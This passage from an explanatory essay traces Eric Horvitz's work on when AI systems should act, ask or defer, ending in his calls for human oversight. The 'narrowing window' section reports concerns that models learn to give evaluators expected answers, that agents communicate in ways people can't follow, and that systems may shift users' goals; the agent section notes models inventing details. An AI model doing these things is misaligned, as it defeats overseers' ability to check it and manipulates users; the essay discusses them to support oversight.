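Several messages together can justify an alert even when none would alone, because one interruption can announce them all. Horvitz and his co-authors warned that adding up the value of each message may overstate the benefit when the messages are about the same subject.

### Shneiderman's objection

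Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doubted that programs should guess what users want. He favoured direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and see immediate, reversible results. His FilmFinder, for example, displayed films as points on a chart, and users narrowed the selection with sliders.

In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman argued that even occasional surprises discourage people from using a system. They have to stop to see what has changed, and they may not know how to reverse it or what the system will do next. Asking first doesn't fully solve this, because the question can interrupt their thinking. He also complained that advocates of software agents rarely discussed who was responsible when an agent failed.

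Shneiderman debated the question in 1997 with Pattie Maes, who developed interface agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the published exchange, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Maes replied that direct manipulation and agents were complementary. She argued that people with an agent still need a good interface, but would prefer to delegate some tasks however good the interface is. For example, she would not repair her own car even if its engine had a perfect interface. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", agreeing that adaptive methods could be useful beneath the surface, as in a car engine, if what the user saw remained predictable.

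Horvitz's 1999 paper was partly a response to this debate. He agreed that designers should not use complex reasoning to patch a bad interface, and he kept direct control available throughout LookOut. Users could start the service with a click, correct its results or switch off its automatic behaviour.

Horvitz's reply deals with the loss of control better than with the loss of predictability. If the threshold depends on how busy the user seems, the same email may produce an appointment one day and nothing the next, for reasons the user can't see. A designer can include the annoyance of a mistake in the utilities, but scoring each decision separately misses the benefit of knowing in advance how a tool will behave. The reply is most convincing when the user can easily check and discard the result, as with a draft appointment.

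### Learning when to ask for a person's answer

A program may also consult a person because the person is better at the task. Researchers use the term deferral for passing a case to a person instead of having the system decide it alone. Designers had usually trained a model to be as accurate as possible by itself and then added a rule for when to consult someone. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained the model and the rule together.

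For each case, let q be the weight that the program gives to the person's answer during training, from 0 to 1, and let c be the cost of asking. One version of their method minimises

loss = error of [q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's answer] + c × q

When q is close to 1, the model's own answer hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates the model's limited capacity on the cases it must handle alone. A second version calculates the value of information. It predicts what the person will say and how that would change the decision, and consults the person if the expected improvement exceeds c.

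Wilder and his co-authors tested the methods on galaxy images labelled by volunteers and on 127 images of lymph-node tissue that pathologists had checked for the spread of breast cancer. They measured the combined loss from errors and queries. For the value-of-information version, joint training reduced this loss on the galaxy images by an average of 39 per cent with the simplest model and about 9 per cent with larger ones. On the medical images, the average reduction was 4.5 per cent with the simplest model and almost zero with the largest. Some of the differences on the medical images were not statistically significant.

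On the medical images, the gains came from a group that contained only 10 per cent of the images but more than 68 per cent of the pathologists' errors. A model trained in the usual way had an error rate of 29 per cent on this group, while the jointly trained model made no errors. But the jointly trained model made more errors on another group, which the pathologists almost always got right. The overall loss fell by 2 per cent.

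Joint training helped most when the model was small, and its advantage grew when missing a cancer counted as twice as bad as a false alarm. A later theoretical paper, *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), derives bounds on how much joint training can gain over separate training when a model's capacity is limited. The 2020 experiments used answers people had already given, so they could not show how people would respond if they received mainly cases that were difficult for a machine.

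### Programming suggestions

An AI programming assistant faces LookOut's problem every time a programmer pauses. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, a study that Horvitz co-authored, applied the 1999 rule to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. A suggestion costs time to generate and check, and saves time only if the programmer accepts it. The assistant should hide it if the probability of acceptance is below

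p* = (checking time + waiting time) / (time to write the code after rejecting − time to edit it after accepting)

If checking takes 4 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 10, the threshold is 5/20, or 0.25.

The researchers had records of 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft, but they could not predict these times well, and their best model explained only 13 per cent of the variation in checking time. They therefore used the estimated probability of acceptance alone and chose thresholds to limit how many useful suggestions the system would hide. In a test on past data, the system could have hidden 25.3 per cent of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7 per cent. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9 per cent, of which programmers had rejected 91.3 per cent. Programmers had accepted 22.5 per cent of all suggestions in the test, so the second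 setting would have hidden about a fifth of the ones they accepted.

In a smaller study of 21 people, adding each programmer's own description of what they were doing, such as thinking or checking code, raised the accuracy of the predictions from 62 to 84 per cent. Copilot's records did not contain this information.

Mozannar and colleagues also showed why acceptance of a suggestion is a poor substitute for its utility. They used a model that predicts acceptance to choose among shorter and longer portions of correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the model was given the first lines of a solution, it often selected a tiny fragment of the rest, and for at least 40 problems it selected only the first token. A short fragment is easier to accept but saves little work. GitHub adopted a minimal version of the filter, but the study did not test whether filtering made programmers more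 productive.

### When should AI agents ask?

Language-model agents can now book flights, buy goods and change records, so a wrong guess may do more harm than opening an unwanted calendar window. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave agents a rule much like Horvitz's, in which a question's net value is the expected improvement in the final action minus a penalty for asking. A language model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability and simulates the possible answers to each question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero. They tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without needing a tuned confidence threshold.

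Sometimes the agent can act first and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, included this option when calculating whether to ask. On simulated household tasks where the agent had to learn a user's preferences, their method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct an answer, the method often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning agents asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased, although reasoning alone cannot reliably reveal a preference the user has never expressed.

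Other researchers have found that models ask too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews studies in which models failed to ask for clarification, especially later in a conversation, or invented missing details. But asking the user is the wrong way to resolve some kinds of uncertainty. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that asks a customer for a ticket number it could have looked up. The agent should look up such facts and ask the customer only about preferences.

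Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the burden on the user as well as success at the task. Each question added a burden of 1, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being unnecessary, as scored by another language model. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions and did not call a tie, their judgement of which took more effort matched this measure 75 per cent of the time. The table gives averages for eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

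| | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Value-of-information rule | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Same limit, with each question checked against memory | 43.9 | 12.0 |

A simple limit cut the demand on users' attention by more than half and kept about 90 per cent of the reward, while the value-of-information rule did not reduce that demand. The result is a reason for caution about using the theory with poor estimates, but it is not a clean test of the theory, because Zhang and colleagues changed the rule they took from Dong and colleagues. Their version estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, which can be a great deal even when the answer would not change what the agent should do. The original rule estimates how much the answer would improve the final action.

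All three experiments used language models to play the users. The experiments can compare strategies under an assumed penalty for asking, but they cannot show how much a real person minds being interrupted.

### When good advice makes decisions worse

Even when a computer offers useful information at the right moment, the person may combine it badly with what they already know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of AI advice into two parts:

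benefit of the advice = value of what it adds to the person's own information − loss from using it badly

An ideal reasoner can always ignore a signal, so free information never makes its decisions worse on average. But people often treat two sources as independent when both rely on the same evidence, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of a disease, and a test result multiplies the odds by four, raising the probability to 50 per cent. An AI system then reports the same finding from the same test. If the doctor treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, the probability rises to 80 per cent, although nobody has learned anything more about the patient. The same double counting occurs when a program passes messages around a belief network with loops.

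In their mathematical model, the outcome depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, advice helps even people who make this mistake. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak system makes decisions worse, and the person and the AI together do better than either alone only once the system is stronger. With high overlap, it is always better to leave the decision entirely to the person or, once the system is good enough, entirely to the AI. If AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best in all three cases.

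These results follow from the model's assumptions and do not show how often each case occurs in practice. But they suggest an advantage of the arrangement Wilder and his co-authors studied, in which the person answers without seeing the machine's answer and the program combines the two. A person who reviews an AI's recommendation as a safeguard usually sees it before forming a judgment, and may count the same evidence twice.

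## How did these ideas shape Horvitz's views on reliability and human oversight?

The calculations in Horvitz's early work start from an existing model, such as one of a patient's lungs or a user's goals. From 2008 he paid more attention to what such models leave out, and later to how people can supervise systems that nobody fully understands. He has drawn some of the links between these subjects himself, but others are a reader's inference.

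### The open world

A program can safely treat its list of possibilities as complete in a closed world such as chess, where the rules define every legal move, but not in a hospital. Horvitz (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), urged researchers to move beyond closed-world methods. He used "open world" for systems with some way to handle gaps in what they sense, represent and infer. Logicians use the term more narrowly, for the assumption that a statement may be true even if no observer knows it.

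Such gaps can defeat the reasoning behind the ventilator program. Suppose its belief network puts the probability of respiratory failure at 0.2. The threshold for using the ventilator was 1/3, so the doctors should not use it. But suppose that 30 per cent of patients with these symptoms have a problem that the network omits, and that 70 per cent of those patients are in respiratory failure. The 0.2 then applies only to the other patients, and

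probability of failure = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35

The doctors should now use the ventilator. More computing would not reveal this, because it only brings the program's estimate closer to 0.2. The expected value of computation (EVC) falls to zero and the program stops, with a precise answer that is wrong for this group of patients.

Horvitz had worked on incomplete models well before 2008. His reading list, *Bounded Rationality & Metareasoning*, includes, under "reflection about decision models & their completeness", a 1993 paper he wrote with K. L. Poh on the value of refining a decision model. But a designer can only put a value on refinements that somebody has thought of, so the 30 per cent in the example has to come from outside the network.

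### Searching for confident errors

A program that asks for help when it is unsure has the same weakness, because it never asks when it is confident and wrong. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kamar, Horvitz and colleagues looked for a way to find these errors. In their example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. It then confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

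The method needs a person who can supply the correct label, and a limit on how many times the program may ask.

1. Collect the cases that the model has confidently placed in one class, such as "cat".
2. Group them by their features and by the model's confidence.
3. Ask the person to label a few cases from each group.
4. Ask more often about groups where errors have turned up, but keep trying the others from time to time.

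Each request has a value:

value of a check = (1 if the model was wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × cost of asking

where γ sets how heavily the cost counts. This is a close relative of the value of information, with the discovery of an error as the gain.

An invented example shows why grouping helps. Suppose a model has confidently labelled 1,000 pictures "cat", and 50 of them show dogs. Checking 50 pictures at random would find 2.5 errors on average. Now suppose the pictures fall into ten groups of 100, and one group contains 41 of the errors. The program could use 20 checks to test two pictures from each group. If these identify the group with the most errors, using the remaining 30 checks there would find about 12 more.

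Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on written reviews and on pictures of cats and dogs, using models whose training data differed systematically from the test data. It came closer to an ideal search than did random checking or simple rules such as starting with the cases the model was least sure about. The advantage depends on errors clustering in groups that the available features can describe. If errors are scattered at random, finding some doesn't help the method find others.

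Horvitz himself partly drew the link to his earlier work. In his reading list, he files the study under bounded rationality, beneath the heading "Blindspots in learning and reasoning", and the 2020 work on learned deferral under "Teaching neural models when to ask people for help". He could have made that connection in hindsight, but Lakkaraju and colleagues also cited the 2008 address at the time.

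### Computational rationality

In *Computational rationality*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) extended the theory from machines to brains. They proposed that intelligent agents aim to maximise expected utility, must approximate it because exact calculation is usually infeasible, and can choose the approximation to suit their needs. Evolution or an engineer may make that choice in advance, or the agent may make it through metareasoning.

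On this view, some apparent mistakes in human judgement result from saving effort. Suppose a person chooses between two options by imagining possible outcomes, and each imagined outcome, or sample, favours the better option with probability 0.8. Suppose also that this option turns out to be right 80 per cent of the time. With one sample, the person is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Taking three samples and following the majority raises the probability to about 0.74.

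If each sample takes one second and acting on the choice takes ten seconds, one sample gives about 3.7 correct choices a minute, three samples give 3.4, and guessing without any gives 3.0. If acting takes a minute, three samples give 0.70 correct choices a minute and one gives 0.67. A person who has to make many quick choices may therefore do best by thinking very little about each.

Gershman and colleagues applied the same idea to sentences such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped". The sentence means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped, but readers tend to take "brought" as the main verb and get stuck. A simulated reader that tracks only a few possible structures often discards the correct one early because it seems unlikely, and then can't recover it.

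They also compared habits with the stored policies that engineers prepare in advance. An animal with long training may keep working for a food even after researchers have made it unpleasant. The habit takes little effort but does not adjust when the world changes.

Almost any mistake can look rational if a theorist decides afterwards how much weight to give mental effort. Gershman and colleagues recognised that their account depends on people being sensitive to mental effort, and they cited independent tests of this. In one kind of experiment, people choose between tasks that differ in difficulty and reward, and they consistently trade one off against the other. In another, people choose sorting strategies that balance time against accuracy for the list they are given. These results support the idea for particular tasks, but Gershman and colleagues conceded that a unifying theory "remains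 mostly a promise for the future".

### The break with neural networks

The 2015 review described a modest role for neural networks in this scheme. They could quickly estimate how good a game position was, while a slower search looked ahead. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) described the rise of neural networks as a break with the tradition he had helped to build.

In the essay, Horvitz says that in his doctoral work on bounded rationality he wanted systems with limited computing power to perform well in the open world. He contrasts the "clear semantics" of systems based on probability and utility with generative models, whose detailed operation largely "remains a mystery". In a belief network for intensive care, a doctor can point to the arrow from "kinked breathing tube" to "airway pressure" and dispute the probability attached to it. A neural network has no such labelled parts,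 so researchers have to study it by experiment, which Horvitz compares to the study of nervous systems.

In an interview for the podcast Pioneers of AI, Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*, Horvitz recalled that in his graduate years "we kind of understood everything about what we were doing". He said he and his colleagues are now "mystified", which he finds exciting because the human mind mystifies him in the same way.

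Citing the 2015 review, Horvitz says he hopes that over the next decade researchers will connect what they observe in neural networks to established theories of inference and action. He offers no such connection himself, though he does not conclude that the earlier theory was wrong.

Much of the oversight Horvitz describes in the essay relies on institutions. As AAAI president, he commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar, California, in 2009 and led to a recurring study at Stanford. In 2016 he became founding chair of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. After seeing an early version of GPT-4 in August 2022, he got permission to show the confidential model to experts in other fields.

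Horvitz chairs a committee on AI ethics at Microsoft, and in the podcast interview he explained how the company decides which uses of AI need special review. It asks whether a system could cause physical or psychological harm, affect someone's access to things such as loans or healthcare, or threaten human rights. Reviewers have examined hundreds of cases and stopped some projects. As with expected utility, the level of scrutiny depends on what is at stake, but the questions don't require anyone to calculate a probability.

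### Lessons from aviation

Institutions can review a system before its release, but somebody also has to watch it in use. Sellen and Horvitz (2024), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, drew on decades of research into people who supervise automatic equipment, especially pilots. They identified four problems:

- Vigilance: people are poor at watching for rare events. In a classic study, even highly motivated people struggled to keep their attention on such a task for more than about half an hour.
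- Takeover: a person who has not been following events may be unable to step in. In 1985, a China Airlines crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, became disoriented, and lost 30,000 feet before recovering.
- De-skilling: people lose the skills they no longer practise, and these are the ones they need when the automation fails. Airlines therefore train pilots on simulated faults.
- Automation bias: people accept a machine's output without question, or fail to act because the machine has not alerted them.

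Horvitz's early theory would predict part of the vigilance problem. Suppose an AI system makes one serious error in every 1,000 outputs, each uncaught error loses 500 points, and a check always catches an error but takes effort worth one point. A check then saves only 0.5 points on average, so a supervisor who weighs effort against benefit will stop checking. At one error in 100, a check would save 5 points on average and be worth the effort. Making a system more reliable can thus weaken the supervision that its remaining errors require. The theory does not explain why people miss rare events even when they are looking hard for them.

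One of Sellen and Horvitz's remedies, which fits this calculation well, is for AI systems to produce well-calibrated confidences, so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that the least confident 1 per cent of outputs contain 90 per cent of the errors. Their error rate is then 9 per cent, and each check gains 45 points. The supervisor can concentrate on these outputs, but would still miss the confident errors that Lakkaraju and colleagues studied.

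Sellen and Horvitz cite the 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interaction as a source for their advice on trust. They also accept automation without detailed supervision when the stakes are low and the system's behaviour is well understood. This resembles LookOut's choice between acting, asking and staying silent.

LookOut acted whenever acting had the highest expected utility, but Sellen and Horvitz want a clear hierarchy with the person in charge, even though they acknowledge that machines make some predictions and diagnoses more accurately than people. They argue that the person is accountable for the result and must consider circumstances the system may have missed. A decision theorist could assign a utility to accountability, but Sellen and Horvitz treat human control as a design principle and do not calculate when it is worth having. Their metaphor also suits Horvitz's employer, which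 sells AI products under the name Copilot.

### A narrowing window

Horvitz's warnings grew broader after 2024. In February 2026, he told an audience at Stanford that people would not understand the full effects of AI on society for decades, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). In June, he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, published *A narrowing window to understand AI*, an editorial in the journal *Science*.

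Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping* describes three trends in the editorial. First, AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, so people can measure the results without knowing what produced them. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity. Second, in what they call interactional opacity, AI agents that work together develop ways of communicating that people can't follow. Third, systems that deal with the same person for a long time may learn that person's fears and need to belong as well as their preferences, and so come to understand people better than people understand the systems.

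Horvitz and West say that AI systems that build other systems should produce explanations as they go. They want researchers to study groups of interacting agents and to encourage the agents to communicate in forms that people can read. A model may learn to give evaluators the answers they expect, so Horvitz and West also want tests that more closely resemble real use. They think partial understanding of how a model works can reveal some risks, so they do not demand a complete account. They also worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

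Liu Xia (2026), in *AI's understanding of humans has begun to surpass humans' understanding of AI*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, adds that Horvitz and West think people must monitor what AI systems do and also notice how the systems change people's own goals and judgement. This goes beyond Horvitz's early work, which took a user's utilities as given. If a program can alter what its user wants, satisfying those wants is not enough to show that it has served the user well.

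Both accounts present a loss of oversight as a consequence of AI's growing complexity, but neither includes a measure of complexity or oversight. They also don't establish how much understanding is enough, or how quickly the opportunity for oversight is shrinking. If a system that people can't understand is asked to explain itself, its explanation may be easy to read but false, so people would need an independent way to check it. Applying the early theory would also mean weighing the value of explanations against the time they take and any loss in performance, to decide when they are worth producing.

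### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The theory also depends on reliable probabilities. If a model's confidence does not reflect how likely it is to be wrong, a rule for when to ask or defer will fail however carefully a designer sets the threshold. One sign of this problem is a model that guesses instead of declining to answer when it lacks the information.

Suppose, hypothetically, that two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 400, the first model answers 60 per cent wrongly and declines the rest, while the second answers only 5 per cent wrongly. The first therefore gives 240 wrong answers, about 29 per cent of all its answers, and the second gives 20, or about 3 per cent. A person could reasonably take the fact that the second model answered at all as a sign that its answer is correct, but could not do the same with the first.

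A high guessing rate does not prove that a model lacks a sense of its own uncertainty. If a right answer gains G points, a wrong one loses L, and declining scores zero, it pays to answer whenever

probability of being right > L / (G + L)

If mistakes carry no penalty, a model should always guess. If a mistake is as bad as a right answer is good, it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.5. If a mistake is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. A model with good probabilities may still guess often because its training rewarded guessing. Counting guesses therefore doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are poor or its utilities are badly chosen, though either problem makes the theory fail in practice.

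Utilities are harder to obtain for a general assistant than for LookOut, which offered one service and let users set their own thresholds. In a November 2025 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Horvitz argued that current AI systems cannot accurately infer human preferences or make decisions for people, according to the student newspaper The Tech (2025). He preferred uses such as suggesting changes to an essay someone has already written.

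### Two readings of the later views

One can read Horvitz's interest in oversight as an application of his early theory. In 1987 he already treated a machine's advice as less valuable when a physician could not follow its reasons. A person who checks an AI system is a source of information, so his rule for when to ask also applies to oversight. The reading list, the citation of the 2008 address and the use of the 1999 paper in the aviation article all come from Horvitz and his co-authors, and they support this interpretation.

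Horvitz may instead have turned to oversight because the theory did not cover neural models. To use its calculations, someone must be able to state the possibilities, trust the probabilities and supply the utilities. His 2024 essay describes a "jump" away from systems that work this way. The 2026 editorial, as Tech Edition and Liu describe it, calls for explanations, realistic tests and continued human curiosity without giving a formula for any of them.

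The evidence favours the first reading for his work on reliability up to 2020, where the methods still weigh the value of a person's answer against the drawbacks of asking. The second fits the editorial better. When people do not know how a system reaches its conclusions, or whether it is changing what they want, they lack the numbers they would need to use Horvitz's theory to decide how closely to supervise it.
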